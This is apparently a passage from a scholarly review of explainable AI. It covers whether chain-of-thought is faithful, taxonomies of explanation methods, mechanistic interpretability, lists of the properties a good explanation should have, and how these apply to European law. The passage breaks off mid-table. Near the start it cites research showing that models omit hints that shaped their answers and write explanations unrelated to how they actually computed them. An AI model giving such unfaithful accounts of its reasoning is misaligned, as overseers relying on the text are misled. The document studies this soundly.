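It is less clear whether reading a model's chain of thought counts as using an explanation method. The model takes its earlier steps as input, so they can be part of the computation, as notes on paper are part of long division. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that regards a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", which would make the text an intermediate result. It also cites research showing that models often keep generating text long after their answer is settled, in which case much of the text plays no part in the decision.

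*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* sets four conditions for a faithful chain:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would affect the answer.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the steps and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
- Completeness: the text mentions every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning.

The last condition is questionable because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

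Their addition example is meant to illustrate incompleteness. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits and did not mention the lookup table. But it gave this explanation after answering, which is different from writing out its reasoning beforehand. Better evidence comes from experiments in which models follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Whether it can depends on how much a complete explanation has to include. The bank could reasonably accept a chain that leaves out some arithmetic, but not one that leaves out the deciding fact.

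Listing a language model's written reasoning (chain-of-thought) next to SHAP as one more explanation method makes it easier to overlook the assumption that the text reflects the model's actual computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on this assumption.

### Three taxonomies for the newer methods

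Calderon and Reichart classify methods mainly by the mechanism each one explains, which can run from input to output, from input to an internal state, or between internal components. A fourth category covers the effect of a concept, such as the writer's gender, on the output. They place seven families of methods in these categories and also label each family's scope, stage, model access and form of presentation. Their taxonomy leaves out Speith's functioning dimension, so perturbation and gradient methods share a family. It also has no family for training-data attribution.

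They put sparse autoencoders under mechanistic interpretability, which they say explains relations between internal components. But a feature labeled "short employment" links a kind of input to an internal state, as a probe does. Other researchers disagree about where sparse autoencoders belong, much as earlier ones did about counterfactuals. Moshkovitz and colleagues list them as concept-based methods, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) treats them as unsupervised probes.

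Calderon and Reichart also used a language model to label about 2,000 papers. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, natural-language explanations made up 31% in language-processing research and 49% in other fields, such as medicine. The figures for mechanistic interpretability were 15% and 3%. A taxonomy for doctors therefore needs finer distinctions among natural-language explanations than among mechanistic methods.

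Zhang, Han and colleagues organize methods by what receives the credit for an output: input features, training data or model components. They then divide each group by technique into perturbation, gradient and linear approximation. Many techniques recur in all three groups:

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (a kind of perturbation) | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
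| Gradients along a path | integrated gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the first row use the same Shapley formula, but for Data Shapley *f*(*S*) is the result after training on only the examples in *S*, so every set requires training a model. In the last row, Datamodels fits a linear model, as LIME does, but to the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. COAR fits a linear model to the outputs of a model with different components removed.

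This is the kind of general result Søgaard wanted from a taxonomy. It also reveals gaps. For example, several methods for features and data use second derivatives, but Zhang, Han and colleagues list none for components. They drop the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods because attribution to components is always model-specific. They acknowledge that their three techniques overlap, since LIME also perturbs the input, and that methods based on sparse autoencoders fit none of them. The scheme also does not cover written reasoning.

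The third taxonomy, from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, orders methods by the strength of their evidence about a model's computation. Behavioral tests show what a model does, input attribution and probing locate relevant information, and mechanistic methods show how the computation produces the behavior. The taxonomy does not use local versus global or model-agnostic versus model-specific as main divisions.

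An analysis counts as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and uses interventions to establish causes. A probe therefore qualifies only when researchers change the activations along the direction it found and observe the effect. Training-data attribution does not qualify, because it traces a model's behavior to the data without examining the internal computation. But the survey lists sparse autoencoders as mechanistic without requiring an intervention, although finding features does not involve one either. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that many of these features may have no causal role.

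The ordering also combines two separate dimensions, whether a method intervenes and whether it examines the model's internals. For example, a method that deletes words from the applicant's letter and records the change in the output intervenes on the input without examining the model's internals.

### What "mechanistic" means

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was working on image classifiers, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people have since used it in four ways:

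- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a network's internals.
- Narrow cultural: research from the community that formed around this work, many of whose members came from AI safety.
- Broad cultural: all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Whether a probe counts as mechanistic therefore depends on the definition. Without an intervention, it meets the broad technical definition but not the narrow one. Under the narrow cultural definition, it depends on who trained the probe. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide that counted activation patching as mechanistic but didn't count the paper it credited with the technique.

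*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses an even stricter definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which requires an explanation to be falsifiable, refer to real entities in the model, and give a step-by-step causal chain. Other definitions require the chain to run from input to output, which would exclude much of the early work, including the discovery of induction heads. These attention heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came next. This discovery explains one part of the process, but not how the model recognizes the pattern.

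Researchers also disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to XAI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call it a research program within XAI and classify it as post-hoc and model-specific. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents mechanistic interpretability as distinct from both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation, because it involves manipulating a model's components to establish what causes a behavior.

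That argument does not support a third category beside the other two, because "post-hoc" describes when researchers apply a method and "causal" describes the evidence it provides. Activation patching on a trained model is both, so a taxonomy that offers the two as alternatives is inconsistent in Søgaard's sense. But "post-hoc" is too narrow for the whole field. Barez and colleagues also cover research on how mechanisms form during training, and networks trained with few connections to make them easier to understand. Mechanistic interpretability is part of XAI if XAI includes all attempts to understand AI models, though it may still be a separate field socially, with its own workshops and vocabulary.

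Much of the separation between mechanistic interpretability and earlier interpretability research in language processing is historical. Researchers in language processing were already studying neurons, attention and probes when people from the mechanistic community turned to language models in 2021. The mechanistic researchers published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods.

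Reviewers who search for either explainable AI or mechanistic interpretability can easily miss work on the other. In the Web of Science database, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, of which 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability and 18% feature attribution. Mechanistic interpretability would therefore be a main category in a taxonomy built from the conference papers, but could reasonably get only a brief mention in one built from the database.

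Choosing among methods is now a problem in the mechanistic literature too. *Mechanist* (2026) sorts 32 methods into eleven families and lists the strengths, limitations and suitable uses of each. It serves a similar purpose to Speith's proposed decision tree, but its user is an AI system selecting methods for its own experiments.

### Old distinctions, new definitions

The distinction between methods built into a model and post-hoc methods, which are applied after training, still applies, but it separates few of the newer methods. Most techniques for language models are post-hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026). *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that labels 140 mechanistic papers, adds a category for analysis during training. It also uses "intrinsic" for analysis before training, whereas older taxonomies use the word for a model that people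 can understand directly.

The terms "local" and "global" need more revision. In the older taxonomies, they describe the range of inputs that an explanation covers. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, "local" refers to small units such as single neurons, and "global" to larger representations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise use "scope" for the part of the network under study. A finding about what one neuron does across all texts is global in the older sense but local in the newer one. A taxonomy that covers both literatures needs two dimensions, one for the range of inputs and one for the part of the model.

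The functioning dimension carries over well to language models if the taxonomy also states what a method perturbs or differentiates, as Zhang, Han and colleagues do. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add a useful distinction between observing a network and intervening in it, as does *The Grammar of Transformers*. The result dimension needs new categories for internal features, circuits and written reasoning.

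The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods is too coarse, because methods differ in the kind of access they need. A bank that uses a language model through a provider's API can read the model's reasoning only if the provider shows it. Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching require the model's activations, which the bank can get by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Even then, the bank cannot trace a rejected application to particular training examples unless the developer also releases the training data.

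## Lists of the properties a good explanation should have

The bank cannot tell from the labels "post-hoc", "local" and "model-agnostic" whether an explanation is any good. LIME has all three labels whether its surrogate fits the bank's model well or badly. Researchers have therefore drawn up lists of the properties that a good explanation should have, along with tests to measure them. Like the taxonomies of methods, the lists differ in their names and boundaries. Two tests of the same property can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders, a problem the taxonomies do not have.

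### Twelve properties

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues drew up Co-12, one of the best-known lists, to review how researchers evaluate explanation methods (*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, 2022). They searched the paper titles of twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a method. A third of these papers offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%.

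The twelve properties come from earlier writing on explanation quality. Nauta and colleagues merged different terms for similar ideas and sorted the resulting properties into three groups.

| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | how faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Content | Completeness | how much of the model's behavior it covers |
| Content | Consistency | whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
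| Content | Continuity | whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | how well it distinguishes this outcome from other possible ones |
| Content | Covariate complexity | how hard its features, and their interactions, are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | how long it is |
| Presentation | Composition | its format and organization |
| Presentation | Confidence | whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
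| User | Context | how relevant it is to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | how well it fits what the user already knows and believes |
| User | Controllability | how far the user can correct it or interact with it |

A letter that lists only the 9 points the rejected applicant lost for her short employment is correct but incomplete, because she also lost 2 points for income. Nauta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of completeness. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, and output-completeness is how well the explanation accounts for the output. A surrogate that reproduces all of the bank's decisions is output-complete even if it works quite differently from the bank's model.

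Correctness and coherence are easy to confuse. Suppose the bank's model relies on postal codes and nobody has noticed. An attribution that gives the postal code the largest share would be correct but look wrong to a loan officer. She cannot tell from the explanation whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Nauta and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate the two properties separately. The two properties researchers measured most often were coherence and output-completeness. In 73 papers, the quantitative tests covered only one property, often coherence.

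### Four clusters of formulas

Nauta and colleagues define the properties in words. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, compared the formulas that researchers use to compute them. They collected formulas from five years of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and from the older work those papers cite. Almost all of the formulas fell into four clusters:

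- Faithfulness: how well the explanation captures the way the model decides.
- Robustness: how much the explanation changes when something else changes, usually the input.
- Complexity: how much effort the explanation takes to understand, which the formulas approximate by its size.
- Homogeneity: whether another property, usually faithfulness, is equally good for different groups of people.

A typical robustness formula is max-sensitivity. It looks at all inputs *x′* within a distance *r* of the input *x* and finds the largest change in the explanation *E*:

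$$\text{max-sensitivity}(x,r)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert$$

For the loan model, one more year of employment changes the SHAP value for employment by 3 points, and €10,000 more income changes the value for income by 2 points. If both steps count as a distance of 1, max-sensitivity for *r* = 1 is 3. The saliency values are 2 and 3 for every applicant, so their max-sensitivity is 0. Both explanations describe the model accurately, and saliency scores better only because a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere. A false explanation that never changed would also score 0. Subhash and colleagues advise making explanations more robust only as long as they remain faithful.

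One complexity formula uses entropy, which is low when a few features account for most of the explanation:

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|E_i(x)|}{\sum_j |E_j(x)|}$$

The rejected applicant's SHAP values of −2 and −9 give shares *p* of 2/11 and 9/11 and an entropy of 0.47. If the baseline is zero income and zero years of employment, the contributions are 10 and 6, and the entropy rises to 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two features. Few readers would find the second explanation harder to understand, since both consist of two numbers. Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not match how people think of complexity.

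Measuring homogeneity can reveal differences between groups that an average hides. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's model for 95% of men and 85% of women. The overall figure may look acceptable, but the faithfulness gap is 10 percentage points, and the surrogate mispredicts the model's decision three times as often for women. Closing the gap can make the surrogate less faithful overall, so one proposal that Subhash and colleagues cite is to maximize faithfulness for the worst-served group.

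They reject plausibility and convincingness as properties. If an explanation looks implausible, either it is unfaithful, which the faithfulness cluster covers, or the model has a problem. In the second case, the explanation has served its purpose by exposing the problem.

Subhash and colleagues say that their formulas let them unify the twelve Co-12 properties into four. This is too strong, because the clusters cover only about half of the twelve, including correctness, continuity and compactness. They leave out composition, context and controllability, and coherence is roughly the plausibility that Subhash and colleagues reject. Researchers have since used such clusters to score explanation methods against the EU AI Act.

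### Seven properties and 41 groups of tests

The largest review of tests is *Unifying VXAI* by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), where the V stands for "evaluation". It covers only tests that need no human participants. Dembinsky and colleagues searched databases, mainly for existing reviews, then followed the reference lists back to the papers that introduced each test. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 of them in full and included 362. They combined the more than 400 tests in these 362 papers, many of them minor variants of one another, into 41 groups.

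They assigned each group to one or more of seven properties:

| Property | Definition | Groups that address it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning | 18 |
| Plausibility | it fits human expectations | 12 |
| Continuity | similar cases get similar explanations | 6 |
| Parsimony | it is concise | 5 |
| Coverage | the method can explain every case | 2 |
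| Consistency | repeated runs give the same explanation | 2 |
| Efficiency | the method is fast and works with many models | 1 |

The number of test groups for a property does not show how much the property matters or how well researchers can measure it. Efficiency needs only one group because a clock is enough to measure speed. Fidelity has 18 partly because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

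The figures by type of explanation are more worrying. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but the literature directly supports only two for natural-language explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 more could be adapted, but found no paper that had done so. So if the bank has a language model write its rejection letters, it will find plenty of tests for SHAP values but hardly any for the letters.

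The search method may exaggerate this gap. Dembinsky and colleagues followed references backwards but did not look for newer papers that cite the ones they had found. They are therefore more likely to have missed recent tests, and most research on whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful is recent.

### Matching the three lists

Dembinsky and colleagues compare their properties with Co-12 and several other lists, but not with the four clusters. In the table below, the matches for the clusters are based on Subhash and colleagues' definitions. A dash means the list has no counterpart.

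| Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| correctness | faithfulness | fidelity |
| completeness | faithfulness | fidelity |
| continuity | robustness | continuity |
| consistency | robustness, in part | consistency |
| compactness | complexity | parsimony |
| covariate complexity | complexity | parsimony |
| coherence | rejected | plausibility |
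| contrastivity | – | plausibility, in part |
| context | – | excluded, though plausibility covers much of it |
| composition | – | excluded |
| confidence | mentioned as "uncertainty" but not analyzed | excluded |
| controllability | – | excluded |
| – | homogeneity | – |
| – | – | coverage |
| – | – | efficiency |

All three lists include faithfulness, stability and simplicity in some form, but they divide them differently. Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness because they consider the two hard to measure separately. An explanation misrepresents the model if it omits an important feature or includes an irrelevant one. A single fidelity score does not show which error a method tends to make, yet the two can have very different consequences for the reader. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a list without false positives, since she may otherwise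 spend years changing something that makes no difference. A scientist looking for new hypotheses about proteins can discard false positives but will never learn about a feature that the explanation omits.

Robustness covers two problems that the other lists separate. LIME's random sampling can produce different explanations for the same applicant in two runs, which is a failure of consistency. Continuity fails when two nearly identical applicants get very different explanations although their scores barely differ. These problems need different remedies. Fixing the random seed would make LIME give the same explanation every time, but the explanations for two similar applicants could still be very different.

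The two lists that use the word "consistency" define it slightly differently. Nauta and colleagues include the requirement that two models with the same outputs for all inputs get the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this out because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. The requirement is reasonable for a method such as LIME, which uses only a model's outputs and so cannot distinguish the two models, but it could penalize a correct explanation from a method meant to reveal a model's internal computation.

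Confidence, context, composition and controllability have no close equivalents in the other lists, mostly because of those lists' scope. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude controllability because measuring it requires users, and confidence because they regard information about certainty as a separate explanation. A property can be important even if it doesn't belong in a review of automated tests. Context may be the most important property on the list for the rejected applicant, because she wants to know what she can change. Fresz and colleagues instead add five properties to Co-12 for legal purposes.

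The lack of a counterpart to homogeneity is harder to justify. Nauta and colleagues put fairness out of scope, and Dembinsky and colleagues exclude it because it concerns the model's behavior instead of the explanation. But a surrogate can be less accurate for women even if the bank's model treats men and women alike, and that inaccuracy is a defect of the explanation.

### One name, different measurements

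A shared name does not guarantee a shared measurement. Subhash and colleagues describe two common tests of faithfulness that both start from the features an explanation ranks highest. One test removes these features, by setting them to a baseline, and the other keeps only these features:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=|f(x)-f(x_{\text{without top}})|$$

$$\text{insufficiency}=|f(x)-f(x_{\text{only top}})|$$

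A high comprehensiveness score is good, because removing truly important features should change the output a lot. A low insufficiency score is good, because the important features alone should nearly reproduce the output.

Suppose the bank awards bonus points. An applicant gets 10 points if she has a guarantor, owns a home, or both, and another 4 if she is an existing customer. An applicant who meets all three conditions gets 14 points. The baseline is an applicant who meets none of them.

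SHAP splits the 10 points equally and assigns 5 to the guarantor, 5 to the home and 4 to being a customer. A simpler method deletes one feature at a time and records the change. It assigns 0 to the guarantor and 0 to the home, because either one can replace the other, and 4 to being a customer. SHAP therefore ranks the guarantor and the home first, while the deletion method ranks being a customer first. The tests give these results:

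| Test | Better score | SHAP | Deletion method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top feature | higher | 0 | 4 | deletion |
| Keep only the top feature | lower | 4 | 10 | SHAP |
| Remove the top two | higher | 10 | 4 | SHAP |
| Keep only the top two | lower | 4 | 0 | deletion |

With one feature, the two tests give opposite rankings of which explanation is more faithful. With two features, both rankings reverse. Dembinsky and colleagues warn about one source of such results, namely that removing a feature may have no effect if another carries the same information.

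Some researchers average the scores over different numbers of features to avoid an arbitrary choice. In this example, SHAP scores better on both tests when averaged over one and two features, with 5 against 4 for comprehensiveness and 4 against 5 for insufficiency, where lower is better. SHAP also does better under a stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference from the baseline. Its values sum to 14, and the deletion method's sum to only 4. But the deletion method correctly measures something different, the number of points the applicant would lose if she lost one thing and kept the rest. If she is thinking of selling her home, the deletion method's value of 0 is more useful than SHAP's 5.

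Different lists can also place the same test under different properties. In the data randomization test, researchers train a second model on the same data with shuffled labels and check that the explanations change. Nauta and colleagues list this test under contrastivity, Dembinsky and colleagues under fidelity, and Subhash and colleagues under robustness. The last placement is especially awkward because explanations should usually change little in a robustness test, but should change a lot in this one. Averaging all the scores in the robustness cluster would therefore mix tests where a small change is good with one where a large change is good.

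Some tests don't measure their property as it is defined. Nauta and colleagues list under coherence a test that compares the results of several explanation methods. The methods could agree with one another and still contradict everything the user believes, for example if they all showed that the bank's model relies on postal codes. The most popular group in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known correct answer. This can test fidelity if researchers built the data so that they know what the model must rely on. If the correct answer is what human annotators marked as important, the test mainly measures plausibility, because the model may have used something else.

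### Properties without a stated purpose

Even if researchers agreed on names and formulas, the bank would still not know which properties it needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that researchers often discuss properties in isolation, without saying which aspect of the model's behavior a property should capture or why it matters for a task. A counterfactual in which the applicant gets the loan because she is ten years younger may be perfectly faithful, but it is of no use to her. Completeness also depends on the purpose. In one of their examples, a saliency map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but gives no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. The map could be complete enough for checking which part of the image the model used, but far too incomplete for deciding on treatment.

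Moshkovitz and colleagues propose task-grounded objective evaluation, which treats the value of a property as a hypothesis to test. For example, a bank might suspect that shorter explanations help loan applicants. It would first give people explanations of different lengths and ask them to choose changes that would get them the loan. If people with shorter explanations chose better, the bank could use length as an automated measure for this task. If not, it would have no reason to prefer short explanations here, even if a general list recommended them. The researchers expect such measures to reduce the need for studies with people, but not to replace them.

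They also offer a checklist for papers on explainability:

- State a precise objective.
- Make claims that an experiment could refute.
- Test faithfulness in a way that suits the objective.
- Name a concrete use.
- Evaluate the explanation in that setting with its intended users.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 12 had used quantitative metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to practical work. The figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, since people who don't know how to check an explanation may never have heard of the metrics, or may have found too many to choose from.

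*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) criticizes taxonomies of properties, including Schwalbe and Finzel's, as "largely descriptive". These taxonomies list goals such as faithfulness, trust and legal compliance side by side, although some depend on others. For instance, an applicant has little reason to trust an unfaithful explanation, so improving the wording of a decision letter will not help if the attributions in it are wrong.

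The paper classifies more than 40 properties and goals by three questions:

- Target: what should have the property? This can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation, the people involved or an institution.
- Functional role: what is the property for? It can provide knowledge, guide action, reduce harm, shape people's understanding and experience, or support a moral or legal justification.
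- Mode of justification: why should anyone accept the requirement? It may rest on measurable facts, on usefulness for another goal, on ethics, or on rules such as laws that govern other requirements.

The next step is to draw a graph of which properties depend on which, judge which parts of it existing techniques can achieve, and turn the gaps into research tasks. In a mandatory audit before an AI system goes on the market, for example, the final goals are legal compliance and informed consent. These depend on properties of the system, such as fairness and robustness, and the auditors need accessible and understandable explanations to check them. Researchers can already measure whether an explanation is faithful, but, except for fairness, they know much less about how explanations could show that a system has the required properties. One resulting task is to work out which explanation methods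 provide evidence about robustness or privacy.

This approach shows where to start better than a flat list does, but it depends heavily on judgment. The paper acknowledges that several graphs may be valid for the same case and that nobody has tested the framework on a large scale. It is also inconsistent about which properties depend on which. In its general instructions, properties of explanations depend on those of the AI system, which depend on human and institutional ones. Its two worked examples reverse this order, so two teams that followed the paper could draw their arrows in opposite directions.

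### The case for general lists

Subhash and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They see properties as a link between explanation methods and the contexts in which people use them. Once the bank knows that its applicants need short explanations without false positives, it can test many methods automatically and reserve expensive user studies for the most promising ones. Another bank with the same needs can reuse the results if it checks that they hold for its own model.

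A general list can also rank its properties. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest putting fidelity first, because an unfaithful explanation can be arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They add that some uses may require different weights. This ranking is much less detailed than a dependency graph, but a bank can apply it without first assembling a team of experts. They also show why a method needs to score well on more than one property. A saliency map that highlights an entire image leaves out nothing important, and an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly consistent, but neither reveals much about the model.

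A list can also help researchers go beyond anecdotal evidence. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series classification, uses Co-12 to choose tests for correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. Readers can compare these tests with the full list to see what the paper did not evaluate. The critics also rely on lists to some extent. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, and the dependency graphs start from a vocabulary of properties collected from earlier work.

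This defense works only if someone has already established which properties a use requires. Subhash and colleagues give plausible examples for loan applicants and scientists but no general procedure. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that the tests also rarely come with a threshold for a good result. The bank can use the tests to tell which of two methods is more faithful to its model by a particular measure, but not whether either is faithful enough for a letter to an applicant.

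## Seventeen properties applied to European law

A law can settle who may demand an explanation and for what purpose, whereas general lists of properties leave the purpose open. Fresz and colleagues identified the properties that explanations need in four fields of European and, in part, German law: the duties of company directors, data protection, product safety and product liability. Most discussion of law and XAI in 2024 concerned the EU's AI Act, and they considered these four fields neglected.

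Fresz and colleagues needed a vocabulary to express legal requirements in technical terms. They noted that many taxonomies compete and chose Co-12, the list by Nauta and colleagues, as the most complete. Completeness is a sensible criterion, since lawyers can't state a requirement that the list has no word for. The four clusters of formulas that Subhash and colleagues identified, for example, include no category for information about certainty, which became one of Fresz and colleagues' main concerns.

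### Five properties that Co-12 lacks

Even Co-12 did not cover everything, so Fresz and colleagues added five properties.

| Added property | Question | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Consilience | Should the explanation combine several methods? | a letter with both SHAP values and a counterfactual |
| Computations | Can the method deliver an explanation in a practical time? | explanations for thousands of applicants a day |
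| Coverage | Should the explanation be local or global? | one score for the applicant, the whole model for a supervisor |
| Counterability | Is there a process for objections? | an employee who can review and reverse the rejection |
| Constancy | Can people store the explanation? | a copy that a court can read years later |

Consilience, counterability and constancy are missing from Co-12 because Nauta and colleagues drew up the list to review papers that introduce new methods. Such papers usually test explanations on a dataset, where nobody objects to a decision or needs the explanation again in two years. The researchers also want to know how good their own method is, not whether to combine it with another. These three properties only become important once an organization uses explanations with real people.

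Computer scientists already knew the other two, coverage and computations. Coverage here is the familiar dimension of scope, which differs from the property that Dembinsky and colleagues call "coverage". Computations is close to the property they call "efficiency".

The extended list therefore mixes properties where more is better, such as correctness, with choices that someone has to make for each use, such as coverage and consilience. Coverage is a choice because a local explanation is not better or worse than a global one.

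### Company directors and the advice of an algorithm

German company directors are personally liable for damage they cause by breaching their duties, and they must prove in court that they were not at fault. Because no director is an expert in everything, the law lets them rely on specialists under certain conditions. *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?* (Strohn, 2012) describes two cases in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice set these conditions. In the first, a managing director kept making payments because an auditor had wrongly concluded that the company was not insolvent, and the court dismissed the claim against him. In the second, the ISION case of 2011, the board of a stock corporation followed a law firm's wrong advice about an unusual way of raising capital, and the court allowed the claim.

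A director who wants to escape liability for following bad advice must meet four conditions:

- She gave the adviser a full account of the company's situation and the necessary documents.
- The adviser was independent.
- The adviser had the right professional qualifications for the question.
- She carefully checked the advice for plausibility.

Fresz and colleagues apply the plausibility check to advice from AI systems. Suppose a model recommends that a bank buy another lender's loans. If its directors see only the recommendation, they have nothing to check. They need a local explanation because they have to judge this recommendation, not the model's behavior in general.

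Strohn's account of the check translates quite directly into properties. The director has to read the opinion thoroughly and consider whether she understands it as a layperson and finds it convincing, but she does not have to redo the expert's work. This check requires coherence and low covariate complexity. If the opinion runs to several hundred pages, she has to ask for a summary, because too much information can defeat its purpose, and this is a legal argument for compactness. Spoken advice is usually not enough for a difficult question, and Strohn recommends that directors record why they found an opinion plausible, since they may have to prove it later. For AI advice, that means storing the explanation, which corresponds to the property of constancy.

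Correctness is harder to secure. The court requires a plausibility check so that directors can't use an opinion merely as cover, but a coherent, unfaithful explanation could still provide that cover. If the model favors the other lender's loans because of the borrowers' postal codes, but the explanation cites their stable incomes, the directors will find the reasons convincing and approve the purchase. A plausibility check can't catch this error because the explanation is plausible. The directors would need separate evidence that the explanation method is faithful to the model, and some indication of how certain its results are.

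None of the seventeen properties matches the condition of independence. Strohn argues that a lawyer who drafted a contract can't also be its independent reviewer, because he will try to show that his work was sound. A language model that justifies its own recommendation raises a similar concern. Consilience is the closest of the seventeen, since a second method can expose an error in the first, but two methods that the same vendor chose and ran are hardly independent.

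The ISION judgment concerned human professionals. Applying it to AI relies on an analogy, which a court could reject because a model has no professional qualification and no duty to warn its client. That court would probably not be more lenient towards directors who follow a model without understanding the reasons for its output.

### What the rejected applicant needs

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions the person has consented to. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

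The regulation mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introductory text. Legal scholars therefore disagreed for years about whether a right to an explanation exists. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concluded that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

The applicant's legal task is to understand the rejection well enough to contest it. She needs a correct explanation, or she would argue against reasons the bank never used. It should also be complete enough to include every reason worth contesting, yet short and simple enough for a layperson. It should be contrastive, so that she can see what separates her from people who got the loan. Counterability matters because an explanation is of little use if nobody at the bank will consider her objection.

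Counterfactuals seem to suit her well, since they are short and Wachter and colleagues proposed them for people in her position. But Fresz and colleagues think a counterfactual alone is not enough. Suppose the loan model also deducts 9 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. An applicant from that district who earns €50,000 and has worked for five years scores 10 + 15 − 9 = 16, and the bank rejects her. The bank writes that she would have got the loan with eight years of employment. This is true, since 10 + 24 − 9 = 25, but the bank does not mention the district deduction, which is the reason she would most want to contest. Without it, she would already have had 25 points.

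An attribution would reveal the deduction. Compared with someone who earns €60,000, has worked for five years and lives elsewhere, the applicant loses 2 points for income, none for employment and 9 for the district. But only a counterfactual shows what would get her the loan, so this case is a good argument for consilience.

Several counterfactuals would help only if one of them changes the address, and the bank may prefer to leave that one out. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* makes this conflict of interest its main objection to post-hoc explanations. The company that has to explain a decision usually also wants to defend it, and can choose among many explanations. For the original applicant, the bank could measure the contributions from a baseline of zero and report +10 and +6, which give her nothing to object to.

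Confidence is a more ambiguous property for the applicant. If an explanation attributes −6 points to employment and −5 to income, but each number could be off by 4, income may be the bigger problem. She should know that before she spends years building up her employment record. But Fresz and colleagues also see a privacy risk. Models often report higher confidence on cases they were trained on than on new ones, so someone could submit a person's details and use the reported confidence to guess whether that person's record was in the training data. If the bank trained the model on customers who had defaulted, a correct guess would reveal that the person had once failed to repay a loan.

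### The Court of Justice on Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, four months after the conference paper by Fresz and colleagues appeared. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested very good credit standing, although the assessment had led to the refusal.

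An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this information was insufficient, but the company disclosed nothing more, and the case went to another court in Vienna for enforcement. That court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. He listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

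The Court of Justice took a different approach. It held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. But a complex formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The main requirements correspond fairly well to properties on the extended list:

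| Requirement in the judgment | Closest property |
|---|---|
| It describes the procedure and principles "actually applied" | correctness |
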